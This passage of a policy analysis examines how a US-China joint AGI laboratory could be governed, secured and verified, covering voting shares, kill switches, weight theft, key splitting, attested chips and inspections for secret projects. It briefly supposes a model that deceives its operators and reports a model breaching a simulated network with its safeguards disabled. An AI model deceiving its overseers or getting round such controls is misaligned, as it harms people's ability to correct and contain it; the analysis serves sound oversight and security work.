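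America's allies would have more influence than their 15% suggests. Without support from outside the founding group, the United States would need nearly all of their votes to reach two-thirds. But it could also outvote everyone else with China's support, since the two countries would have 75% between them if China held the full 23%. Forethought's main proposal guards against this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement.

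The draft is also not entirely clear about which shares carry votes. It gives voting rights in proportion to equity and denies them only to companies and individuals, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and not for non-members in good standing. The reserved 10% might therefore carry no votes when held by countries that never joined. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that two-thirds means two-thirds of the shares that can vote.

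| Who can vote, besides the founders | US share of votes | All founders | China, if it bought the full 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of the 23% (all countries) and holders of the reserved 10% | 52.0% | 67.0% | 23.0% |
| Buyers of the 23% (all countries) only | 57.8% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Holders of the reserved 10% only, because companies bought the 23% | 67.5% | 87.0% | – |
| Nobody | 77.6% | 100% | – |

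Under the draft treaty, the United States could make every major decision alone if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points of equity on sale, or at least 12 if the reserved shares carried no votes. It would probably also have this control at the start, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and nobody could vote with those shares until the first sale. The United States could then choose the developer and set the AI's values before any outside country had bought a vote. Restoring the six-of-nine rule would solve the problem for the allies, but not for China.

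A pause in training isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could order or refuse one alone. The members would have to adopt a "responsible scaling policy", rules set in advance for the safeguards that more capable models require, and they could write automatic pauses into it. But the policy would need a two-thirds vote, so the United States could block any version it disliked.

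Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project could evolve into a world government, so these votes might eventually cover much more than a laboratory. It recommends fixed voting shares under a temporary arrangement, and the draft treaty provides for permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's European members could expect the American lead in satellites to shrink before they renegotiated. If AGI instead widened the American lead over China, the United States would have less need to make concessions to China by the time permanent terms were due.

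Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The faults in the draft are easy to fix, but China's limited role is deliberate. China could earn profits, buy advanced chips and, if it provided more than 1% of the investment, sit on the board, but it could not stop anything the founders agreed on.

### When two equal partners disagree

An equal partnership would give China and the United States each a veto over every decision. Goldstein and Salib give no rule for breaking a deadlock. Much would therefore depend on what the laboratory did by default while its owners disagreed.

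Suppose tests suggest that a new model deceives its operators, and the American side wants to stop training while the Chinese side wants to continue. If training requires both sides' consent, either side can stop it. This is the safer rule, but a country with a secret project could demand repeated pauses to hold the laboratory back. Requiring both sides' consent to stop would let either country make the other take part in training it considers reckless.

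The partners could let either side stop training for 60 days and require joint consent for anything longer. They could also agree in advance on test results that would stop training automatically. They would then be arguing about the rule before either side knew whom it would favour, although they might still disagree later about whether a model had failed. Unlike MAGIC, the laboratory would have competitors, which could overtake it during a long deadlock.

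Intelsat's 60-day rule wouldn't help, because it worked by reducing the number of partners that the largest member needed, and an equal partnership has no largest member. A tie-breaker would have to come from outside, for example from a neutral chair or a group of other countries. If the United States and China each held 45% of the votes and other countries held 10%, those countries would decide every dispute between the two, and both powers would have good reason to bribe or threaten them.

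The two governments could more easily avoid disputes over deployment when the danger stayed local, because each could decide which products to allow at home. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon threatens both countries wherever it runs, so both would want a veto. Disputes over military use would be even harder to avoid. A mutual veto would stop either army from using the model without its rival's permission, but if there were no veto, the laboratory would be arming both sides against each other.

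The plan to fine-tune an American and a Chinese version would remove some arguments about values, such as how a model should discuss Taiwan. The partners would still need common limits, for instance on whether the American version could help plan a cyberattack on China. Forethought's draft treaty says that an AI should not be loyal to any single country or person, and equal partners might want the same rule. But a government that fine-tuned its own version in private could remove that restraint. To prevent this, the two governments would have to supervise each other's fine-tuning, including that of military versions.

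Equal votes also wouldn't guarantee equal bargaining power. As the earlier worked example showed, a clear leader may do slightly better by racing, while the laggard does far worse, so only the leader could credibly threaten to walk out. The gap would narrow as the laggard's engineers learned from their new colleagues, and once the two countries were evenly matched, neither would want to leave. The United States would therefore probably win more of the early disputes than the later ones. American negotiators could foresee this, which gives them a reason to refuse equal votes.

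### The power of the host

All these voting rules work only if the country hosting the data centres obeys them. A data centre depends on local electricity, staff and law. The host government can send in soldiers or order the operators to ignore the board. Its partners would then have to choose between protests, sanctions and force.

The host would be more tempted to seize the data centres as the project succeeded. Early on, it would need its partners' money, talent and chips, but once it had AGI it might need none of them. Forethought worries that the United States could take full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI.

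Even so, its plan places half of the project's computing power in the United States. This would make the project more attractive to Washington, and electricity is cheaper and its supply easier to expand in the United States than in most of the other founding countries. The remaining founders would host the other half. China would host none, so the founders could cut off its access without seizing anything.

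Equal partners could put half of the machines in each country. If the partnership collapsed, each would keep its half and, presumably, a copy of the weights, so neither would gain a sudden advantage. But the United States would have to let a huge number of advanced chips into China, and would lose them in a split. Training one model across two sites an ocean apart would probably also be slower than training it in one place.

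Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a neutral host and suggest a country like Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. A small host would be less able to use a stolen AGI against the rest of the world, but also less able to resist pressure from Washington or Beijing. Singapore also has little spare land for the largest data centres.

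80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027. The United States might build new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build them in Canada, so that if their agreement broke down, each could destroy the other's machines without attacking its homeland. A joint laboratory could use the same arrangement, though Kokotajlo himself wants several companies in several countries to stay roughly level.

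### What a kill switch would do

Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to a kill switch that could disable a data centre remotely. It also proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders. If the United States seized the machines, any other founder could shut them down, so the United States would have less to gain by seizing them. China would not be a founder, so it would not have access to a switch.

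The off switches would undermine the voting rules. The eight smaller founders would average less than 2% of the votes each, yet any of them could shut down the whole project. A government that lost a vote on deployment could threaten to do so. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, says in a footnote that "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this."

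Another danger is that a holder uses its switch wrongly because of a false alarm, a hacked system or a reckless leader. If, for illustration, each of nine independent holders had a 2% chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 17% in a year and 60% over five years. Requiring two holders to act together would cut the yearly figure to about 1.3%.

A partnership of two can't use that remedy. If both had to agree to a shutdown, the country that had seized the machines would refuse. The United States and China would each need a switch that worked without the other's consent, and would have to accept the risk of error. Under the same 2% assumption, that risk is about 4% a year, or 18% over five years.

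In a crisis, the switches could make both sides more dangerous. If China suspected that American technicians were about to disconnect its switch, it would have to use the switch at once or lose it. A country with a secret backup project could also shut down the joint laboratory on purpose, leaving its rival with nothing. The damage would be worse if hospitals, power grids or armies depended on the shared model, because the victim might treat a shutdown as an act of war.

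A false alarm would do much less damage if the switch only paused the machines instead of destroying the chips, but a host that held the building might find a way to restart the machines. The Forethought footnote suggests a milder alternative, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. One panicking government could no longer stop everything, but the threat would also be weaker. If China destroyed its half of the chips in an equal partnership, the United States would still have the other half.

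Kill switches also have to take effect before anyone copies the model. If the host has already moved a usable copy of the weights to other data centres, shutting down the original machines won't disable that copy.

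## Keeping model weights secure when the partner is a rival

The partners would also have to agree on who can access the weights. A joint laboratory could lose its technology if outsiders stole the weights, a partner government seized them, or staff took home the know-how to build something similar. Seizure is a danger only in designs where that government doesn't already hold a copy.

### Two copies or one sealed copy

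Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, both governments would receive the weights. Neither would need to keep them secret from the other, but thieves could steal them from either country's site. If each site had a 10% chance of losing the weights in any year, and the two risks were independent, the chance of a loss from at least one site would be 19% a year (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Over five years it would be about 65%, compared with 41% for a single site.

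One partner can't do much alone to reduce the joint risk of theft. If the American site cut its risk to 2% and the Chinese site stayed at 10%, the joint risk would still be about 12%. So each country would want to inspect the other's defences, but each would hesitate to allow inspections because inspectors would also learn how to break in.

The comparison is a little unfair to the shared design. An American company has more reason to fear Chinese state hackers than almost any other attacker, but China wouldn't need to steal weights it already had as a partner. If China accounted for seven of the ten percentage points, the risk from everyone else would be about 3% at each site and 6% overall.

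The alternative is for the laboratory to encrypt the weights and let both countries use the model remotely, without either holding a copy it could run elsewhere. This would leave fewer copies to steal, but each government would have to trust the people in the building, the holders of the encryption key and the makers of the chips.

### How far today's laboratories are from the top level

Discussions of AI security mostly use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, an American research organisation. The scale's five levels describe the attackers that a system can probably stop. At level 3, the outside attackers resemble ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. At level 5, they resemble 1,000 experts with years to work, up to $1 billion, and access that a powerful state has built up over decades.

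*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale from weights to know-how. The table lists some of the measures it adds at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some added measures for know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
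| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No personal devices, formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated networks, strict travel policies, reporting of relationships |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-style clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at about level 3. They have adopted a few level 4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run. But recent security failures have been far simpler than a state operation. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool.

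Level 5 security is still at the research stage. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of it, and companies will probably not reach it before AI automates AI research unless they change course. The task force published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026 and wants the level to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic aims to make most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. A joint laboratory that opened soon would therefore start about two levels short of Level 5, even though its model weights might be the most valuable target for theft in the world.

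Attackers are also improving quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the British government institute built without deliberately leaving a way in. The institute spent five months on the network and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

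The result is evidence about ordinary corporate defences and doesn't show that a level 5 network would be breached. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also turned off the model's cyber safeguards. That last caveat would matter less for a joint laboratory, because a government with its own copy of the weights could remove the safeguards itself.

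RAND's scale measures attackers by their people and money, and AI is changing what a given amount of money buys. The level 2 attacker has a budget of up to $10,000, which would pay for about 60 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity task AI can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. If the faster pace held for the two years it might take to construct a secure building, AI could reliably complete tasks more than 30 times as long. Defenders would have the same models, and a joint laboratory should have the best ones, but they can't use software to speed up construction or staff vetting.

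### American and Chinese staff in one building

Thiergart and colleagues would cut the laboratory's network off from the outside world and keep the weights in even more isolated rooms within it. Equipment at the edge of these rooms would physically limit how fast data can leave. The draft doesn't set a number, but at 10 kilobytes a second, for example, copying out one terabyte of weights would take more than three years.

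This limit would be awkward for partners who wanted half of the machines in each country. The draft requires each weight enclave to sit in a single facility, and larger transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Dividing the data centres equally, which protects each partner against the other, could therefore conflict with the best protection against thieves.

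Staff would fall into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present there at all times. Staff in the higher tiers would report foreign contacts and planned travel, and those in the top tier would also accept restrictions on later jobs.

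The draft does not ban foreigners, and it lists the screening of people who aren't US citizens as an open question. But its next versions will draw on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, a set of security rules for classified cloud systems. The personnel rule, as copied in myctrl.tools' *PS-3(4) Personnel Screening*, requires special approval for foreign users and restricts administrators to US citizens, nationals and "U.S. persons", a category that includes permanent residents. An engineer who came from Beijing for the project could therefore not administer the systems.

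Governments sometimes make exceptions to their security rules for partners. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, a notice from the US agency that handles clearances, lets citizens of NATO countries see NATO secrets for a specific contract. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 142.3C* (2026) exempts some requests for project information from its controls on foreign nationals if their countries are formal members of a collaboration the department sponsors. A treaty could create a similar exception for a joint laboratory. But NATO members are allies, and they spend little of their counterintelligence effort on keeping military technology from one another.

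Many Chinese researchers already work in American laboratories, so nationality itself is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites figures showing that 38% of the researchers publishing at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. But this arrangement is fragile. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models off worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the government relented at the end of the month.

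Just Security recommends judging people by their conduct and contacts instead of their citizenship. Companies could adapt an existing arms-export rule that screens for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents, and business ties there. This works for a researcher who has emigrated from China and settled in California, but it can't work for someone the Chinese government chose for the project and expects to return, because continuing contact with Beijing is part of the job. American employees at a Chinese site would fail a Chinese version of the test for the same reason.

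The two governments could vet all staff jointly, but each would then have to give the other files on its own people's debts, families and foreign contacts, which is the information intelligence services look for when recruiting spies. More probably, each would vet its own staff and assume that the other's employees reported to their own government.

Some level 5 rules would work well under that assumption. The two people in a sensitive room could be one American and one Chinese, who are less likely to conspire with each other than two colleagues from the same country. The draft standard also calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. One could be American and the other Chinese. A spy would have to defeat both, and each government would need to trust only its own device.

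### Know-how leaves with people

The same precautions do little to protect know-how. Under a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, copying out the weights would take three years, but a 2,000-word description of a new training method would take about a second. A researcher could also remember the method. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as their top concern, including employees who reveal things in casual conversation.

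Researchers can carry home knowledge that makes up for a lack of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a year of progress is equivalent to having nearly three times as many chips, and two years to having about eight times as many. If China's engineers took a year's worth of American methods to a national project, they would make up for a good part of China's chip shortage. American engineers could take Chinese methods home too, but they would gain less if the United States had started with better methods.

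The usual remedy is to divide the work into compartments so that each researcher knows only one part, and at level 5 nobody works across the most sensitive parts. This protects a company against a single planted employee, but it would be much weaker against a partner government with people throughout the laboratory. With one Chinese researcher in each of ten compartments, no individual would know the whole method, but Beijing could assemble it by debriefing all ten.

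The partners could keep each other's staff out of some compartments, but this would limit the exchange of ideas that is meant to keep the laboratory ahead. A joint laboratory would probably have to assume that both governments have its know-how, and use compartments mainly to keep it from everyone else. Either government could then use the shared methods in its own secret project.

Strict rules would also drive away some of the people the laboratory needs. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Level 4 and 5 security would require "wrenching cultural changes" at AI companies and would probably hurt recruitment and slow research. Many researchers would prefer a competitor that let them go home at night, although very high pay might persuade some to join.

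### Splitting the key

Secret sharing can prevent any one government from unlocking a sealed model alone. The laboratory encrypts the weights and splits the decryption key into shares, and a set number of holders must combine their shares to recover the key.

Suppose, for example, that the key is the number 7. Someone draws a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step, so its height is 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. Three holders each receive one of these points. Any two of them can draw the line, follow it back to the start and find the 7. One holder alone cannot, because lines from any starting height can pass through a single point. A curve that takes three points to determine would require three holders, and so on. Real systems use enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so that too few points reveal nothing about the key.

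The difficult part is choosing how many holders must agree to unlock the weights. If either of two partners can unlock them alone, either can take them, but if both must agree, either can shut the project down by refusing. A two-thirds rule needs more than two members, because with two it still requires both to agree.

For illustration, the table assumes that each holder has an independent 10% chance per year of letting thieves copy its share, and a separate 10% chance of withholding it when the others want it.

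| Holders needed | Who can unlock | Who can block | Thieves get enough shares | Too few holders cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | Either | Only both together | 19% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | Only both together | Either | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 6 of 9 | Any six | Any four | Less than 0.01% | 0.8% |

A third holder helps a good deal, but only if it is independent. If Singapore held the third share, it could join either the United States or China in unlocking the weights against the other's wishes. Both powers would pressure Singapore, and either might try to steal its share.

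The last row of the table shows Forethought's rule, which would require two-thirds of the nine founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The figures are too optimistic for this group, because the eight founders other than the US are American allies and might all give in to the same pressure. China wouldn't hold a share. If it replaced one of the founders, the other eight could still unlock the model without it, and China could block them only if three of them joined it. Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible" and acknowledges that a project with more participants might be harder to secure.

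Splitting the key also protects a model only while it is stored. Chips need the decrypted weights in memory to run the model, so a model in daily use has to stay decrypted. The key holders might vote once to start the model and then have no further say, even if the host copied the weights from its own machines.

### Who makes the chips

Confidential computing could close that gap. The chip decrypts the weights, uses them in a protected area, and encrypts anything that leaves. The machine's owner can power it and read its answers but can't see the weights. The chip can also send a remote party cryptographic proof of its identity and the software it is running, which is called attestation. A government could then release its share of the key only to a chip that proved it was running the agreed program, and could require fresh proof every day.

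Today's chips can't do all of this reliably. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection. Manufacturers also leave physical attacks out of the threats they design for. This omission, which may be reasonable for a bank renting cloud computing, is serious for a joint laboratory because the host government would have the chips in its own building and could have its best engineers work on them for months. A host might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone, and current products have no defence against this.

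Researchers are working on both problems. A 2024 design called Ascend-CC removes the need to trust the separate processor. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, but neither item is an unusual choice. New protections take years to reach the market because engineers have to design them into a chip before manufacturing begins.

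Even with better chips, the partners would have to trust the manufacturer. Attestation relies on secret keys inside each chip, and it is only credible if the manufacturer kept no copies of those keys and built in no hidden weakness. Washington could order Nvidia, an American company, to cooperate, and Beijing could do the same with Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips. Whichever chips the laboratory chose, one partner would be relying on attestations that the other could secretly forge.

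Two encryption devices, one from each country, can be chained so that a spy has to defeat both. This doesn't protect the weights inside a processor, which has to decrypt them to compute with them. A single compromised chip design could therefore leak everything it handled. The partners could let each other's engineers inspect the designs and take apart randomly chosen chips, but Nvidia would then be showing its most valuable designs to the country that most wants to copy them.

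Equal partners could avoid relying on such a seal if each kept a copy of the weights and accepted the higher risk of theft. A project that put its machines mainly in one country, or gave China only remote access, would not have this option. Its other members would have to trust the host until someone built chips that could resist tampering by the owner of the building.

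## Checking that neither country runs a better project in secret

A member country that keeps its own copy of the laboratory's model weights can continue training the model in secret. The laboratory reassures its members only while it has the best model, and sharing the weights would give each member an ideal starting point for building a better one.

Either country could take each new joint model to a national data centre and train it further, using methods its engineers learned at the laboratory. It would also get each improvement the laboratory made to the joint model, so its national version need never fall far behind. If the extra training failed, the country would still have the joint model.

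The gain from cheating might be small, because the laboratory would have more chips than any secret project and its next release could erase a modest lead. But a small lead could grow quickly if AI began to improve itself, and a government might care only about being ahead in one field, such as cyberattacks. Suspicion alone might also lead a government to start its own project as insurance, since each would know how easily the other could cheat.

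Sealed weights would make cheating harder. To copy the model, a partner with only remote access would have to rebuild it using its engineers' know-how, which would take a large data centre, or train another model on the original's answers. The laboratory might notice a partner collecting the huge number of answers needed.

### Would the laboratory's own terms prevent it?

An equal split of chips would limit what either country could gain by cheating, because neither would have a larger declared stock to draw on. But chips that run a model can generally also train one, so the split would equip both countries for secret projects. The partners would have to count each other's chips to know that the split was equal. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing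 power.) Even 100,000 chips would fill ten data centres of 10,000 chips each.

High pay might draw the best engineers into the shared laboratory and leave national projects short of talent, but a secret project needs few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. They cite the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A government could recall that many people from the shared laboratory. If copies of the shared model could do AI research, a secret project would need even fewer.

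The Future of Life Institute's design would in effect ban frontier training outside the laboratory, which would address private projects directly. But the ban's effectiveness would depend on verification, which would have to extend far beyond the laboratory.

### What a ban on outside training would require

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the best idea of what enforcement would involve. A globally monitored AI project appears in it only as a possible condition for lifting the restrictions later, but a joint laboratory that wanted to stop outside competitors would need many of the same rules:

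- **Training limits.** Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- **Declared chips.** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to register these groups and must update the register every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips.
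- **Monitored factories.** Inspectors follow new AI chips from production to installation. A factory that they can't monitor has to stop making them.
- **Challenge inspections.** A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

As drafted, the treaty would let either the United States or China veto an inspection on its own territory, because both are founding members of the Executive Council, which must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The partners in a joint laboratory could avoid this problem by letting each country order a few inspections a year without the other's consent, although negotiators disputed inspection rights in the nuclear talks of 1946.

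The draft would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions. It also envisages stronger action, justified as self-defence, to disrupt a dangerous project. Within a partnership, the obvious first penalty is expulsion, but an expelled member with a copy of the weights would lose only future models.

A joint laboratory could not adopt the treaty's ban on research into better training methods, because it would exist partly to do that research. Scher and colleagues consider the ban essential. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, a forbidden model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller data centres. The laboratory would continue this trend, and its staff could take the new methods to both capitals. Policing a ban alongside a joint laboratory would therefore probably be harder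 than policing a general halt.

### Turning a promise into checkable claims

Inspectors can't directly confirm that neither country has a better model than the shared laboratory's, because a model's weights fit on a few disks that are easy to hide. The partners would have to check narrower claims instead, such as that each country has declared all its large groups of chips, and that declared chips outside the laboratory aren't training frontier models.

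Breaking goals down in this way is central to *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors, who include American, European and Chinese researchers, draw lessons from past cooperation and examine how the two countries could check shared commitments on cross-border risks. They don't propose a joint laboratory, but the countries would face the same question if they built one.

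Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and audits fit naturally under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and monitoring equipment in data centres under infrastructure. A partnership would need a mixture because the methods fail in different ways. An inspector can search an undeclared building but can't see what a chip is computing. Cryptographic proofs can show that, but they can't reveal a chip that nobody declared.

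Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how to develop verification tools that both sides trust. This matters because each government would distrust a monitoring device the other had made. Their paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a framework, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

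Nuclear arms control offers encouraging precedents, several of which Scher and colleagues discuss. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years. Without entering the factories, they could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency now has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. AI is harder to check from outside, because a data centre running a permitted model can look much like one training a forbidden model.

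### Finding the chips

Governments can already find the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues say that sites with more than 10,000 H100s usually have electrical substations, large buildings and heat signatures that satellites can detect. Their power lines are also hard to hide. Detection becomes uncertain at 1,000 chips and may be quite difficult below 100.

The table shows how quickly hidden groups of chips could reach the draft treaty's limits. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed.

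| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the limit for further training (10²³ FLOP) | Time to reach the limit for a new model (10²⁴ FLOP) | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | Good, from satellites and power use |
| 1,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 12 days | 4 months | Poor without records or informants |
| 16 | 10 weeks | 2 years | Very poor without records or informants |

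The limit on further training matters most if the partners have private copies of the shared model. A thousand hidden chips could exceed the limit in little more than a day, and in a year they could do about ten times as much computation as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. That would still be a small amount compared with what a laboratory with the most computing power in the world could do. A hidden site of this size would be better suited to improving the shared model at particular tasks than to overtaking the laboratory in general.

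To find smaller sites, inspectors would rely on paperwork and people. Sales records are useful because Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks on exported chips that could be in place in about a year. But China's own supply chain is growing, and an accurate count of its chips would depend on access to Chinese factories. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that AI developers' reports about themselves can't replace outside checks, and the same applies to reports by a government that might be running a secret project.

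### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can make sure the chips are switched off, or replace the fast cables between them with slow ones. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slow cables prevent training but still allow the chips to run models. New training methods might weaken this safeguard.

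Recomputation would allow more normal use of the chips. The operator declares what its chips have been doing, a device on the network records evidence of the traffic, and inspectors rerun random samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. If 1% of the declared work were false, 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one false piece. The method depends on a complete record, since inspectors can't sample work that the device missed.

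Engineers are now testing such systems on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which uses network monitors on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring methods and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies build these tools and would benefit if governments wanted them.

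Cryptography might let a country prove what its chips did while keeping its secrets. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that a developer can already prove some facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data. Lawfare suggests that the United States and China could use related techniques to check a treaty. These techniques would especially appeal to a partner worried that inspectors were spies, but nobody has shown that they can police frontier training across two countries.

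Estimates of readiness differ, partly because they concern different arrangements. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A pause in training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by researchers from Oxford and other institutions, concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

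*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes between confirming that chips only run approved models and confirming that training stays within agreed limits. The second check is arguably harder, but it allows some training to continue. If all frontier training took place in a joint laboratory, most other data centres might need only the first check. Carmakers and medical researchers that train their own specialised models would need exceptions, which a secret project could use as cover.

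Running an approved model can also be dangerous if the model is good enough to do AI research. A country could then use permitted chips to invent better training methods without training any models. Scher and colleagues admit that it is unclear how hard this use would be to monitor. They expect the problem to grow as models improve, as they would in a joint laboratory.

### Following people and putting devices on chips

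The draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. None of this requires new technology. A joint laboratory would make this monitoring easier, because colleagues would notice if a group of Chinese or American experts resigned together and stopped answering messages. But a government could coach its researchers before an interview, and some researchers would leave for innocent reasons.

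Whistleblowers could reveal projects that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and expect whistleblowers to be useful whatever the size of the hidden site. This assumes that people inside a secret project would be worried enough about AI to betray their own government, but engineers who thought they were protecting their country from a cheating rival might not be.

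Devices built into chips could eventually report the chips' location, identify forbidden training or switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that mechanisms robust enough for rival states would take two to five years to develop. Writing in late 2025, they knew of no significant progress and thought that period had barely begun. Adding the devices to existing chips might take another year or two. Software updates could provide location tracking sooner, but an owner could refuse to install them and a capable government could probably defeat them.

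| What to check | What works now | What is still research or unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Registers, sales records and spot checks | Accounting for smuggled chips and secret production |
| Large data centres | Satellites and power monitoring, above about 10,000 H100s | Reliable detection at 1,000 H100s or fewer |
| Training runs | Inspectors, slow cables and shutting machines down | Recomputation and cryptographic proof at full scale |
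| Staff movements | Interviews, job records and whistleblowers | Finding a small team that its government protects |
| Devices on chips | Little that would stop a determined state | Tamper-proof location tracking, monitoring and shutdown |

### Could the same checks replace the laboratory?

A joint laboratory can guarantee parity only if the United States and China can find each other's secret projects. But if they can, they could use the same inspections to enforce limits on their separate AI projects, without sharing weights or moving chips. Limits might even be easier to enforce, because neither country would be given its rival's best model and methods to build on.

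Supporters can reply that a country is more likely to obey an agreement that gives it something valuable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the international bodies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons both attract members by supporting peaceful uses of the technology. A joint laboratory would offer its members the best AI model in the world, and a member that cheated would risk losing access to the next one.

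The earlier worked example can show how strong this reply is. Complying with the joint project was worth 54 points to each country. Suppose limits without a laboratory are worth only 45, because both countries give up some benefits. If inspectors catch a cheat before its project succeeds, the agreement collapses into an even race worth 35. As before, a secret project is as risky as an open race, and a cheat whose project fails without being caught keeps the benefits of parity.

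| Arrangement | Secret project's chance of success | Chance of being caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | 100% | 46% |
| Joint laboratory | 70% | 29% |
| Limits only | 100% | 71% |
| Limits only | 70% | 59% |
| Limits only | 40% | 29% |

If a secret project is equally likely to succeed under the laboratory and under the limits, the laboratory can work with much weaker verification. But a private copy of the frontier model should make success more likely. If it raised the chance from 40% to 70%, the laboratory would need inspections as good as those the limits need, and the benefits of sharing would no longer make compliance easier to secure.

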